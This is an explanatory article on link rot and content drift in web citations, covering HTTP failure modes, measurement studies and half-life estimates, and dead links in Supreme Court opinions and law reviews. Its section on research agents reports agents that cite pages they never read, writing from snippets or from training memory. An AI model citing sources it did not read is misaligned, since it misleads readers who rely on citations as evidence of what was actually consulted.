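# Dead Links, Changed Pages and the Reliability of AI Research Agents

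## How a web citation works and how it fails

A web citation is a reference that gives a web address, or URL, where readers can find a source. Judges, scholars, Wikipedia editors and AI systems that search the web and write reports with footnotes all rely on these citations. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) traces their weakness to who keeps the source. Libraries hold many copies of a printed source, while a cited web page usually stays with one host, who can change it, move it or take it down. Researchers have measured the resulting losses for decades.

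One example of a web citation comes from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning, and wrote separately about how brutal some games had become. One of his examples was *School Shooter*, in which players re-enact the killings at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech. In footnote 14, he adds that a website had withdrawn the game after criticism and that the developer might offer it on its own site. For this he cites an item headed "Inside the Sick Site of a School Shooter Mod", dated March 26, 2011, at ssnat.com.

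### From the address to the page

To open that address, a browser first looks up the name ssnat.com in the domain name system (DNS), a worldwide directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Owners have to renew their domain name registrations. If nobody renews, the lookup eventually fails, and the reader gets an error from the browser, which never contacted a web server. If a new owner takes the name, the lookup succeeds but leads to the new owner's machine. This appears to be what happened to ssnat.com. Zittrain and colleagues found that by 2014 the address showed only a message from someone who had noticed the footnote. The writer congratulated visitors on not having cited the page in the Supreme Court Reporter, as Alito had, and reflected on how briefly linked information lasts.

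Once the client (a browser or any other program that requests pages) has the numerical address, it opens a connection to the server. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the standard for these exchanges, also requires the client to check a certificate that verifies the server's identity if the address begins with "https". If the certificate is invalid, a person may get a warning and choose to continue, but an automated client should log the error and end the connection. A lapsed certificate can therefore block a program from a page that people can still read. The server may also fail to respond, and the failed connection doesn't show whether the outage is temporary or permanent. Thousands of normally stable .gov pages were temporarily unavailable during the partial US federal government shutdown in late 2013.

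Once connected, the client requests the page. The server replies with a three-digit status code, usually followed by some content. Code 200 means that the request succeeded. Under the standard, a server sends code 404 ("Not Found") when it finds no current version of the page, or when the operator does not want to disclose that one exists. The code does not indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent. Code 410 ("Gone") means that the page has been removed, probably permanently. A server sends it only if the operator knows this and configures the server accordingly, and Zittrain and colleagues almost never encountered a 410 among the links they tested.

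Queensland Government's *HTTP status references*, a guide to choosing HTTP status codes, assigns 404 to several different situations: a page under review, a restricted page whose existence should be hidden from the public, an address with no page, and an address where nobody is sure whether a page ever existed. A 404 alone therefore doesn't show whether a page has disappeared or the address was wrong from the start. The difference matters for AI systems because they also invent addresses.

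Code 403, "Forbidden", means that the server understood the request and refuses it. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) notes that many sites actively try to keep out automated data collection. The same address can open for a person and, a second later, return a 403 or a puzzle meant to weed out robots to a program. According to Google, its crawlers (the programs that collect pages for its search engine) treat nearly every code in the 400s as a sign that the content does not exist. That is reasonable for a search index, but a citation checker that did the same would report a blocked page as a dead one.

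Paywalls are harder to recognise. The standard reserves code 402, "Payment Required", for future use. A newspaper can send code 200 with two paragraphs of an article and a subscription form, and Zittrain and colleagues found paywalls at some addresses that had returned a 200.

Codes in the 300s are for redirects. They indicate that the page has, or may have, another address, which the server normally supplies. Code 301 marks the move as permanent, 302 as temporary. Browsers usually go to the new address without asking the reader, and Google's crawlers follow up to ten redirects in a row by default, keeping only what they find at the last address. A citation survives the move if the site's operator has matched each old address to its new one, but operators often don't do this. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia first kept its documents on the UN's website, and many articles in the *Harvard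 Human Rights Journal* cited them there. The tribunal moved to its own domain in 2001, and when Zittrain and colleagues looked, all of the old document addresses led to the new home page. Someone following a footnote to a particular indictment reached a working page but still had to search for the document.

A related failure is the soft 404, in which the server returns a 200 code, indicating success, but the page is a notice that the content is missing. A person would recognise this at a glance, but a program that checks only the code treats the link as working. To detect soft 404s, the program also has to assess the text, as Google does when it flags pages that look empty or resemble an error message.

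Every step can also succeed when the text has changed. In a 2009 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer relied on a count of stations from the website of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which then funded public radio and television in the United States. The corporation updated the count without dating the change. Zittrain and colleagues found that the number on the site no longer matched the one in the dissent. A reader could not tell from the page whether the count had changed since the dissent or the Justice had copied it wrongly.

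### Link rot, content drift and reference rot

*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) divides these failures into link rot and content drift. Link rot occurs when a web address no longer returns any page because the page, site or domain is gone. Content drift occurs when the address still works but what it shows has changed so much that it no longer matches what the author cited. The term "reference rot" covers both, and Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues had already used it in this sense in *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014).

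The home page of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory is an example of content drift. An article published in August 2009 cites the page, and archived copies from May and late August of that year differ dramatically in both text and layout. A new banner or copyright year alone would not count as content drift. Like ssnat.com, the IceCube address points to a site's front page, which its owners have good reason to keep changing.

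Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. At ssnat.com the original page has vanished, but the address still works and shows something else, so by these definitions it is a case of content drift. A soft 404 also returns a page, although the material is as lost to the reader as if the server had returned a real 404 error. Zittrain and colleagues call such pages "link rot in disguise". They also use "reference rot" more narrowly than Jones and colleagues do, for links that still work but no longer show the cited information. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) refers to "reference rot and content drift", as though the first did not include the second. Because usage still varies, anyone comparing two studies has to check what each one counted.

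The distinction between link rot and content drift matters in practice because it affects whether a reader can detect the problem. Jones and colleagues observe that a reader who follows a dead link gets an error message and knows that something is missing. A drifted page looks ordinary, so the reader cannot tell whether it is the page the author saw.

### Three questions about a citation

According to Zittrain and colleagues, a good citation lets an interested reader find what the author used, verify it and learn more from it. Whether a web citation still does this depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether the address works, whether it shows the same page the author cited, and whether that page supports the claim.

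A program can test whether addresses work, through long lists and without supervision, as far as status codes allow.

Checking whether a cited page has changed requires an earlier copy and, preferably, the date the author viewed the page. Scholarly articles rarely give that date in machine-readable form, so Jones and colleagues had to use the publication date instead. Alito's opinion is unusually good in this respect. In a footnote, he gives June 24, 2011 as the date of the visit for all its internet materials and states that copies are in the Clerk of Court's case file. Gallagher Law Library (2015) also published on its blog a snapshot (a dated copy held by a web archive) of ssnat.com, which the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine captured on April 14, 2011. The blog gives March 26 as the date of Alito's visit, but that is the date of the cited item. Going by the footnote's date, the snapshot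 is ten weeks older than the visit, which is long enough for a front page to change, so the Clerk's copy is better evidence of what Alito read.

Whether the page supports the claim is a separate question, because a person or a capable program has to compare the page with the sentence that cites it. A page that hasn't changed may never have supported the claim, if the author misread it. A heavily changed page may still contain the relevant passage, and a dead link may once have led to a page that fully supported the claim, which a surviving copy would show.

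Even careful studies do not always separate whether a page is unchanged from whether it supports the text that cites it. Zittrain and colleagues had a research assistant open each sampled link and judge whether the page matched the footnote. That test is sensible when there is no original copy to compare, but it combines the two questions. In the law journal part of the study, when the assistant could not tell, the team tended to mark the material as unavailable.

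### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads pages over many steps and writes a report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work to a few operations. The agent sends a query to a search engine, which looks it up in an index of pages collected earlier and returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts). The agent fetches some of those addresses, adds their text to a pool of evidence, and searches again until it stops and writes. Between steps it keeps what *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) calls a research state: the current plan, the evidence so far and intermediate products such as analyses. Some designs divide the work among several agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one in which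 reader agents extract passages with their citations, an aggregator condenses these into short reports, and a writer agent produces the final text, so a sentence in that text can be two summaries removed from the page it cites.

Lapsed domains, removed pages and blocks all make a fetch fail, and Yu and colleagues include each of them in their catalogue of errors. After a failed fetch, the agent still has the page's title, address and snippet from the search results, because a search index lags behind the web. Google, for example, takes time to stop using an address that has begun to return a 404. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on snippets without opening the source, and agents that fill gaps in a report with what the underlying model learned in training. In either case, the finished sentence may link to a page that the agent never read.

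Readers of a law review article don't see the research being done, but a named person read the source and can say what it contained, and editors checked the footnotes before publication. Someone who receives an agent's report often has nothing else, so the citations are the main evidence of what the agent read. When a citation fails, the reader cannot tell whether the page has since disappeared, whether the agent was blocked from it and wrote from a snippet, or whether the address never existed. The quality of the answer is little help because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a correct result may come from faulty reasoning and a wrong one gives few clues about where the process broke down. A person following the run would have seen the fetch fail and could have discounted what came after it. Some systems give the reader part of this information. The one described in *MuninAI* (2026) records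 with each citation whether the agent had the full text, an abstract or only a snippet.

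## How link rot is measured and how fast web pages disappear

To measure link rot, researchers collect web addresses that once worked, request each one and count how many fail. They have to choose where the addresses come from, which responses count as a dead page, and how often to retry. These choices greatly affect the measured rate. In 2024 Chapekis and colleagues reported that 25% of web pages from the previous decade had disappeared, while Stox, of the search-marketing company Ahrefs, reported that 66.5% of links had rotted over roughly the same period.

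### Drawing a sample and requesting each address

Nobody has a list of all the pages that have ever existed, so every sample comes from some earlier record of the web. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center drew theirs from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies part of the web. Other researchers start from the Wayback Machine, from links in newspaper articles, or from the footnotes of court opinions and scholarly articles. Pages missing from the record used can't enter the sample. Samples therefore favour long-lived pages, because a page that lasts a week will often disappear before a monthly crawler can copy it.

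Researchers also need to know how old each address is. An archive records when it first captured a page, which may be long after the page went up. A page that Common Crawl fetched in 2013, for example, could already have been ten years old. A link in a dated newspaper article gives a clearer starting date, since the writer presumably found it working around the time of publication.

A program then requests every address on the list. Because one failed request is weak evidence that a page is gone, Chapekis and colleagues made four rounds of checks between October 12 and November 6, 2023. In the first round, the program waited only one second for a response. In the second, it retried the pages that had not returned a 200 code, using randomised browser headers, which describe the client to the server. Ten days later, it retried the addresses that had returned no status code or a 429 ("Too Many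 Requests"), and waited longer for a response. In the last round, it looked up the addresses that still had not responded in the domain name system.

A page that was down throughout those weeks and came back in December would still count as lost. In another part of the study, the team followed nearly 5 million tweets for up to three months, and 6% disappeared and then became visible again, for example because an account had temporarily gone private.

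### Deciding which responses count as dead

Under Pew's rule, a page was inaccessible if its domain was missing from the domain name system (DNS) or if the server returned one of nine codes: 204, 400, 404, 410, 500, 501, 502, 503 or 523. Every other page counted as accessible, including pages that returned a 403 to Pew's program, pages that timed out for reasons other than DNS, and soft 404s. Chapekis and colleagues call this the most conservative estimate possible, and it is mostly conservative, because it counts many lost pages as accessible. But it can also count working pages as lost, because a 503 usually signals a temporary overload or maintenance, and a 500 or 502 can also come from a temporary fault. A note under the report's main chart also counts pages that "did not return a valid status code" as inaccessible, which seems to conflict with the methodology's treatment of timeouts.

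Garg, Alam and colleagues at Old Dominion University, the Internet Archive and the Filecoin Foundation used a stricter rule in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024). They counted an address as alive only if it led, after any redirects, to a status code in the 200s, so blocks and timeouts counted as dead. Of their 27.3 million addresses, 25.1% ended in a code in the 400s, which includes the refusals that Pew would not have counted as dead. Another 39.6% failed in some other way, such as a missing domain, a server error, a timeout or a faulty redirect.

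Their treatment of redirects greatly affected the result. In June 2023 the team requested every address without following redirects, and found 15% alive, 45% dead and 40% redirecting. When they followed the redirects in September, the share alive rose to 35%. Whether 35% is right depends on where the redirects lead. *Not Here, Go There* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) sorted the redirects that led to a definite result into two groups. About 6 million only changed the form of the address, for example from "http" to "https", and slightly under half of these reached a working page. The other 3.5 million led to a different address. For example, the address of an old job listing on a Colorado School of Mines alumni site now redirects to the school's home page.

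Going by these figures, about 2.5 million of the addresses counted as alive had redirected to a different address. Counting them as dead would lower the share alive from 35% to about 26%. The team also counted about 1.5 million redirects as dead because their crawler could not follow them. Some of these gave an invalid address, but others had the redirect instruction in the page itself, where a browser would have followed it. If all 1.5 million worked, the share alive would be about 41%.

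Some researchers report the doubtful cases separately. Stox lists a further 6.45% of links with temporary errors. These pages may or may not still exist, and counting them as rotted would bring the total to 73%. *Where did the old web go?* (2026) is a study by 0.mk, a URL shortener (a service that gives long addresses a short alias) whose users were mostly in Macedonia. Its operators recovered an old database and in August 2026 followed 655,178 links created between 2009 and 2014. Of these, 76.7% did not load. Counting each destination once, the failure rate was 78.7%, but 6% of the destinations had returned a 403 or a 429 and may have been blocking the crawler. Not counting those as failures would lower the rate to about 73%, so blocking explains only a small part of the losses in this sample. More than half of the links failed before any server had returned a status code.

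### Three large studies

For the main part of the Pew study, Chapekis and colleagues took about 91,000 pages from each year's crawl from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in all. By October 2023, 25% were inaccessible. Of all the pages, 16% were gone from sites that still worked, and 9% were on domains that had stopped functioning entirely. The loss was 38% among pages from 2013, about a fifth among those from 2021, and 8% among those from 2023.

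The decline between those years is uneven, with a loss of 26% for pages from 2017 and 32% for pages from 2019. This is probably because Common Crawl did not collect the same mix of pages every year. The yearly samples were about the same size, so their average loss should be close to the headline figure of 25%, but it is slightly higher, at about 27%. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, also gives 27%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

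Pew also checked links on pages that still existed in 2023. It found that 11% of the reference links on English Wikipedia were dead, as were 6% of the links on government pages and 5% of the outside links on news pages. The shares of pages with at least one dead link were higher, at 54% for Wikipedia, because a page with many links can easily contain a dead one even if each link is unlikely to be dead. These percentages can't be converted into a rate of decay because the links were of unknown and mixed ages. Editors also repair dead links, which lowers the count. According to the Internet Archive, a single project has fixed more than 30 million of them on hundreds of wikis.

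The Old Dominion study drew on the Wayback Machine's index and covers pages that the archive first captured between 1996 and 2021. In 2023, 35% of the addresses still worked. Nearly half of the oldest addresses, those from 1996 to 2000, still worked, compared with roughly 40% of those from 2012 to 2021.

Much of this odd result comes from how the team built the sample, as described in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a file containing every 6,000th line of the archive's index. The index has one line for each capture of a page, so pages with many captures were more likely to enter the sample. To make up part of a shortage of pages from the early years, the team added the home pages of sites whose inner pages were already in the data. They also cut back heavily on popular domains (1.3 million addresses at github.com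 would have added little) and, for most later years, removed 90% of the domains that had only one address. These steps are reasonable for a study of how the web has changed, but the 35% is an average over a deliberately balanced collection, and a different balance would have given a different average. The team accepts this and doubts that an unbiased sample of the web is possible.

*The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Harvard Law School, 2021) examines links that journalists chose to include in New York Times articles. John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain wrote the study and summarised it in the Columbia Journalism Review. Engineers at the newspaper extracted the links from articles published between 1996 and mid-2019. Of the 2,283,445 links to other sites, 72% were deep links, which lead to a particular page rather than a site's home page. A script visited each deep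 link and labelled it intact or rotted. Overall, 25% of the deep links had rotted. The share was 6% for links from 2018, 43% for those from 2008 and 72% for those from 1998.

To check for content drift, people then examined 4,500 links drawn at random from those the script had labelled intact. In 13% of cases, the page no longer showed the information the article had referred to. For example, a 2008 article linked to the official page of a New York City Council member, but the address now shows the district's current member. The share of links that had drifted was 4% for those from 2019 and 25% for those from 2009. If the sample is typical of all the intact links, about 35% of the deep links in the Times no longer lead to what the journalist meant, compared with the 25% that the script could detect.

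### From losses to half-lives

It is hard to compare a loss of 38% after ten years with one of 72% after more than twenty, so researchers often convert such figures into a half-life, the time after which half of a set of addresses no longer work. The simplest model assumes that every address has the same risk of dying in any given year, however old it is. The share S still alive after t years is then

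S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of ten years, half of the addresses survive ten years and a quarter survive twenty. Solving for h gives

h = t / log₂(1/S)

For Pew's pages from 2013, S is 0.62 and t is 10. The base-2 logarithm of 1/0.62 is 0.69, so the half-life is 10/0.69, or about 14.5 years. Pew's pages from 2021 lost about a fifth in two years, a half-life of about 6 years. The Times links from 1998 lost 72% in 23 years, a half-life of about 12.5 years. The Columbia Journalism Review article does not date the crawl, so the Times figure assumes it ran in 2021, the year of publication. If it ran in mid-2019, when the set of articles ends, the half-life is closer to 11 years.

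Results from 2026 suggest that links from the same period can decay at different rates. To approximate the Times study, the Internet Archive collected about 88,000 outside links from Times pages published in 2013 and found that 40% were dead. The Archive had presented the work by 2025, so the links were probably 11 or 12 years old when it tested them, which implies a half-life of 15 or 16 years. The 0.mk links, most of which date from 2013 and 2014, have a half-life of only about 6 years.

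Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, estimated decay without requesting any pages, by comparing 15 crawls of German university websites that ran between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 universities and stopped after roughly 100 million records, so none was complete. The further apart two crawls were in time, the fewer addresses they shared. In the paper's model, the share of one crawl's addresses that reappear in another crawl t years later is c × αᵗ, where c is the fraction of the reachable addresses that a crawl captures and α is the fraction that persists from one year to the next. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so its height at t = 0 gives c and its slope gives α. The estimates were 46% for c and 73% for α, and the latter corresponds to a half-life of 2.2 years. Cited addresses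 probably have a longer half-life, because the model also counts an address as lost when the crawler can no longer reach it through links, even if it would still open for someone who had saved it.

| Study | Addresses | Share lost | Time elapsed | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages crawled in 2023 | 8% | about 6 months | about 4 years |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages crawled in 2021 | about 20% | 2 years | about 6 years |
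| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages crawled in 2013 | 38% | 10 years | 14.5 years |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Times deep links from 2018 | 6% | 1 to 3 years | 11 to 34 years |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Times deep links from 2008 | 43% | 11 to 13 years | 14 to 16 years |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Times deep links from 1998 | 72% | 21 to 23 years | 11 to 12.5 years |
| Internet Archive | Times links from 2013 | 40% | 11 to 12 years | 15 to 16 years |
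| 0.mk | Shortened links, mostly from 2013 and 2014 | 77% | 12 to 13 years | about 6 years |
| Paris and colleagues | German university addresses | 27% | 1 year | 2.2 years |

Garg and colleagues at Old Dominion estimated half-lives more directly, from a survival curve, which shows the share of pages still alive at each age. They built the curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research. At each age when pages die, the method divides the number of deaths by the number of pages still under observation and lowers the curve by that fraction of its current height. The half-life is the age at which the curve reaches 50%, which was about 2 years for all pages, 9 years for home pages and 1 year for deep links.

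The team calculated these numbers from 7.4 million addresses, all of which were already dead in 2023. The main advantage of the Kaplan–Meier method is that it can include subjects who are still alive when a study ends, but the team included no working pages. Leaving them out makes the estimated half-life too short. With a half-life of 2 years, only about 17% of the pages from 2012 to 2021 should have been working in 2023, but about 40% were. A half-life of about four and a half years would match that share.

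Other features of the calculation bias the estimates in different directions. The team excluded addresses that the archive had captured only once or never captured successfully, many of which may have been very short-lived. They also dated each death to the first failed capture after the last successful one, which can be years too late if the crawler seldom returned. The gap between home pages and deep links is so wide that these biases probably don't explain it, but the exact values are uncertain.

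For the same reason, the data cannot show that newer pages die sooner. A poster from the project, also titled *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, 6 to 7 years for the early 2000s, and six months to 3 years for 2003 to 2021. A page from 2015 that was dead by 2023 cannot have lasted more than eight years, whereas a dead page from 1997 may have lasted 25. In a sample of only dead pages, recent ones will therefore look short-lived even if pages last as long as they used to. The added home pages from the early years widen the difference.

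### Why the half-lives disagree

In the Pew data, the implied half-life rises from about 4 years for web pages from 2023 to 14.5 years for pages from 2013. If all pages had the same constant risk of disappearing, the half-life would not depend on how long researchers waited. Part of the rise may reflect differences between the yearly samples, but the tweets Pew tracked show the same pattern within a single group. Chapekis and colleagues found that 1% of the tweets were gone within an hour, 3% within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. The loss in the first hour implies a half-life of about three days, while the loss in the first month implies one of more than four months, because tweets that survived the early losses were much less likely to disappear.

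*Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) reports that Koehler, in work from around 2000, found a half-life of about two years for web pages. The test set reached a "steady state" after losing about 67% of its addresses over four years. If the half-life had stayed at two years, the set would have lost 94% by the eighth year.

This pattern can appear even if the risk for an individual page does not fall with age. Suppose half of a sample is deep links with a half-life of 1 year and the other half is home pages with a half-life of 9 years. After one year, 71% of the addresses survive, which implies a single half-life of about 2 years. After ten years, 23% survive, which implies nearly 5 years, because almost all the remaining addresses are home pages. The estimated half-life can therefore depend considerably on the proportion of home pages in the sample and on how long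 after sampling the links are checked.

The Times links do not fit this pattern. If the crawl ran in mid-2019, the links from 2018, 2008 and 1998 give half-lives of 11, 14 and 11 years, roughly what a constant risk would produce. If it ran in 2021, the figures are 34, 16 and 12.5 years, so the implied half-life falls with age. Neither set of figures shows a rush of early losses. Perhaps journalists mostly link to established sites rather than pages that vanish within weeks. The 1998 links may also have disappeared partly because of what the web was like then, and not only because of their age. A single crawl cannot separate these two explanations, because its oldest links all date from the web's early years.

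The sets of links differ in more than age. Macedonian users shared links through 0.mk to personal blogs, forums, photo hosts and local news. Of the 133,605 hosts that the operators could check, about three quarters had no addresses that loaded. The Times links from 2013 were about as old, but only 40% of them were dead.

*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) tested the assumption of a uniform risk using Common Crawl's data from 2020 to 2025. It measured how much pairs of crawls overlapped and how the total number of distinct domains grew as more crawls were added. Under a single survival rate, both calculations should give the same answer, but they did not. The overlap depends mostly on sites that keep turning up, while the growth depends mostly on sites that come and go. The two results agreed much better once the model included a permanent core alongside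 a changing "shell". The core made up about 40% of the domains in Common Crawl, but only 6% of the addresses in the German university crawls. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a domain normally outlives most of its pages. The model also simplifies by assuming that the core never disappears, and some remaining disagreement between the results suggests that the shell is itself a mixture.

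No single half-life describes the web. Measured losses among similar links of a similar age give a better estimate of how many citations in a document will still work. For deep links in a newspaper, the loss might be 43% after about a decade. The 2-year half-life from Old Dominion would predict a loss of about 97% over ten years, far more than the Times study found.

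## Dead links in court opinions, law reviews and scholarly articles

Under the doctrine of stare decisis, courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers and judges need to see what those decisions rest on. *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (Liebler and Liebert, 2013) draws on Paul Axel-Lute's account of the purpose of a legal citation, which is to show readers what kind of authority supports a statement and where to find it. If a cited link dies, the decision still binds lower courts, but they can no longer examine that part of its basis.

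The loss is more serious when judges have done their own research. Each side in a trial can challenge the other's evidence, but the parties usually cannot contest facts that judges find for themselves before the case is decided, so the link may be the only way to check them. Allison Orr Larsen, whose findings Liebler and Liebert summarise, looked at more than 100 of the most important Supreme Court cases from 2000 to 2010. In 56% of them, the opinions mentioned facts that the justices had found themselves. Her search, which was not exhaustive, also found 72 places where justices cited a website for statistics they had found themselves.

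Some dead links had led to central evidence. In *Scott v. Harris*, a case about a police car chase, the majority and the dissent disagreed about what a video showed. The majority put the video on the Court's website and wrote that it was "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself". In *Kelly v. California*, Justices Stevens and Breyer discussed a film the jury had seen about a murder victim, and cited a copy on the same website. Liebler and Liebert found both links dead. The Court still had the videos online at new addresses, but the old links did not redirect to them.

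Other losses matter less than they first appear to. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, the Court stopped a trial judge from streaming a trial to other courthouses, and the link it cited was dead three years later. The passage that Liebler and Liebert quote shows that the missing document was a press release listing the courthouses, though they describe it as the policy that the Court was reviewing. The opinion itself names the courthouses, and the Internet Archive had a copy of the press release.

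Web pages are also a small part of what courts cite. The ABA Journal's *'Link rot' is degrading legal research and case cites* (2013) reports that Arturo Torres found web links made up, on average, less than 2% of the citations in Texas court opinions. Most of the other citations are presumably to cases and statutes, which readers can find in print or in legal databases.

### Supreme Court opinions

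Liebler and Liebert searched a legal database for every web citation in Supreme Court opinions up to the end of the 2009–2010 term. They found 430, in 144 cases. Justice David Souter was the first to cite web pages, in 1996, and the Court cited more than 90 in 2008. At least one link appeared in each of 114 majority opinions. Of the 430 links, 29% no longer worked. In March 2013, the Internet Archive had copies for 68% of the dead ones.

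They also found no clear relationship between a link's age and whether it worked, though nearly every other study has found one. They reason that if age mattered, many more of the dead links would be in early cases. But the Court cited few web pages in its first years online, so early cases would have few dead links even if most of their links had failed. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because one case accounts for 23 of the links, and links in the same opinion often lead to the same site, where they can all fail at once. The result is therefore weak evidence that old links are as safe as new ones.

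Zittrain and colleagues obtained a much higher figure from a similar set of opinions. In June 2013 they extracted 555 links from a database of all Supreme Court opinions and requested each one; 353 returned a 200 code and 202 did not. Over the next two days, research assistants opened every page that had returned a 200 and checked it for the material cited in the footnote. Only 277 pages still showed it, so 278 of the 555 links, about half, no longer led to the cited material.

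Zittrain and colleagues at Harvard give three reasons why their figure differs from Liebler and Liebert's. Liebler and Liebert counted links that returned an error page, which is link rot. The Harvard team also counted pages that loaded but no longer showed the cited material, so their figure measures reference rot. They also tested later and included two more terms of the Court.

In their count, 202 links, or 36% of the total, failed the automatic check, compared with Liebler and Liebert's 29%. The later date, the extra terms and any other differences in method therefore explain an estimated 7 of the 21 percentage points between the studies. The other 14 or so come from the 76 pages that assistants rejected after opening them. Most of these pages had gone without the server reporting an error, as 32 had redirected elsewhere and 29 were soft 404s. Only five were the right page with updated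 information.

### Law journals

Zittrain and colleagues extracted the links from the footnotes of articles published between the late 1990s and the summer of 2012 in three Harvard journals: the *Harvard Law Review*, the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* and the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*. Between 60% and 67% of each journal's links returned a 200, the HTTP code for success. One research assistant then checked a sample by hand and found the cited material at only 27% to 34% of the addresses. The widely quoted figure that more than 70% of the links suffer from reference rot comes from this check.

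That figure is probably too high because the sample contained too many failed links. The team chose a separate sample size for each status code, large enough for a 5% margin of error, so links with rarer codes were much more likely to be sampled. Two thirds of all the *Harvard Law Review*'s links had returned a 200, but the journal's sample contained 350 links that had returned a 200 and at least 582 that had not.

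The published tables have the figures needed to correct for this. Multiplying the share of links that returned a 200 by the share of those pages that passed the hand check gives roughly the share of all links that still show the cited material.

| Journal | Returned a 200 | Of these, still showed the material | Estimated share of all links | Share reported for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harvard Law Review* | 66.8% | 68% | 45% | 26.8% |
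| *Journal of Law and Technology* | 65.2% | 66% | 43% | 34.2% |
| *Human Rights Journal* | 59.9% | 64% | 38% | 29.9% |

By this estimate, 55% to 62% of the links no longer led to the cited material. It counts every link with an error code as lost, though some that returned a 403 to the program may have opened for a person. At most 3.3% of any journal's links returned a 403. The Supreme Court figure doesn't have this problem, because the assistants opened every page that had returned a 200.

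Earlier legal studies, which Liebler and Liebert summarise, found faster losses. In June 2001, Mary Rumsey tested links in law review articles published since 1997 and found that 38% of those from 2001 and 70% of those from 1997 were already dead. In 2002, 85% of the web citations in federal appellate opinions from 1997 were inaccessible. These losses imply a half-life of about two years. Liebler and Liebert also quote a half-life of 1.4 years for legal citations. At that rate, only about 8% of links would last five years, which is hard to reconcile with the 71% of Supreme Court links that they themselves found working. Links from the late 1990s seem to have been unusually fragile.

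### The Chesapeake series

These studies tested links of different ages at one point in time, whereas a group of law libraries followed one set of addresses for several years. In 2007, Georgetown's law library and the state law libraries of Maryland and Virginia began saving copies of law and policy documents from the web. *"Link Rot" and Legal Resources on the Web* (Chesapeake Digital Preservation Group, 2011) describes their fourth yearly check on whether the documents were still at their original addresses. Liebler and Liebert give the counts up to 2012 for a random sample of 579 documents. The half-lives below treat the addresses as one year old at the first check.

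| Year of check | Dead addresses | Share of the sample | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 48 | 8.3% | 8 years |
| 2009 | 83 | 14.3% | 9 years |
| 2010 | 160 | 27.6% | 6.4 years |
| 2011 | 176 | 30.4% | 7.7 years |
| 2012 | 218 | 37.7% | 7.3 years |
| 2013 | about 256 | 44.2% | 7.1 years |

The last figure comes from Free Government Information's *Link Rot up to 51% for .gov domains*, which attributes it to a larger sample of documents selected up to 2013. But the post also gives it as a 6.5-point increase over 2012, which exactly matches the original sample, and Zittrain and colleagues attribute it to the original documents too.

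The implied half-life stays between 6 and 9 years, whereas in Pew's data on ordinary web pages it was about 4 years for new pages and more than 14 for old ones. One possible reason is that the librarians chose documents they thought worth keeping, so the sample had few of the pages that vanish within weeks. That choice also limits what the series shows about other legal citations. Zittrain and colleagues point out that the archive holds items such as pamphlets on government employees' health insurance, while legal scholars often cite news stories and individual web pages.

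Losses varied widely from year to year. Between the 2009 and 2010 checks, 77 addresses died, and only 16 in the following year. The group asked in its 2011 report whether link rot had reached a plateau, but another 42 addresses had died by 2012. Losses are probably uneven because reorganising a single website can break many addresses at once. In February 2014, Free Government Information noticed that Georgetown's press release about the 2012 results was no longer at its address.

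Government sites were no more stable than the rest. More than 90% of the sampled addresses were on state government, .gov or .org sites, according to infoDOCKET's *2011 report on link rot*. From 2008 to 2010, the share of dead addresses rose from 10% to 25% on .gov sites and from 10.8% to 32.1% on state sites. By 2013, 51% of the .gov addresses were dead. Rhodes (2010) calls such sites "seemingly stable" in *Breaking Down Link Rot*, which analyses the first three years.

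The main legal measurements are more than a decade old, but writers still rely on them. The North Carolina Bar Association (2025), for example, used the Harvard team's figures of 70% and 50% to describe the problem. Practice has changed since those measurements, and by the end of 2019 courts had published nearly 1,500 opinions containing permanent links from Perma.cc, a service that saves copies of cited pages. The old rates may therefore overstate losses in recent opinions, but they remain the best available guide to opinions and articles from before about 2013.

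### Early half-lives in scholarship

Computer scientists began measuring the same problem in their own literature around 2000. *The Decay and Failures of Web References* (Spinellis, 2003) examined 4,224 addresses published in two computing magazines, *IEEE Computer* and *Communications of the ACM*, from 1995 to 1999, and found that 28% failed in June 2000. About 20% failed within a year of publication and roughly another 10% in each of the next three years, so half had failed after four years. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* (McCown, Chan and colleagues, 2005) tested 4,387 addresses from an online magazine about digital libraries 72 times each between September 2004 and February 2005. At the last check, 6% of the links from 2004 and 52% of those from 1995 were dead. The paper estimated a half-life of ten years.

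McCown and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Authors who write about digital preservation may choose their links with care. *D-Lib* also published articles faster, so links had less time to die before readers saw them. Many of its links were also newer, from a period when websites were perhaps better managed.

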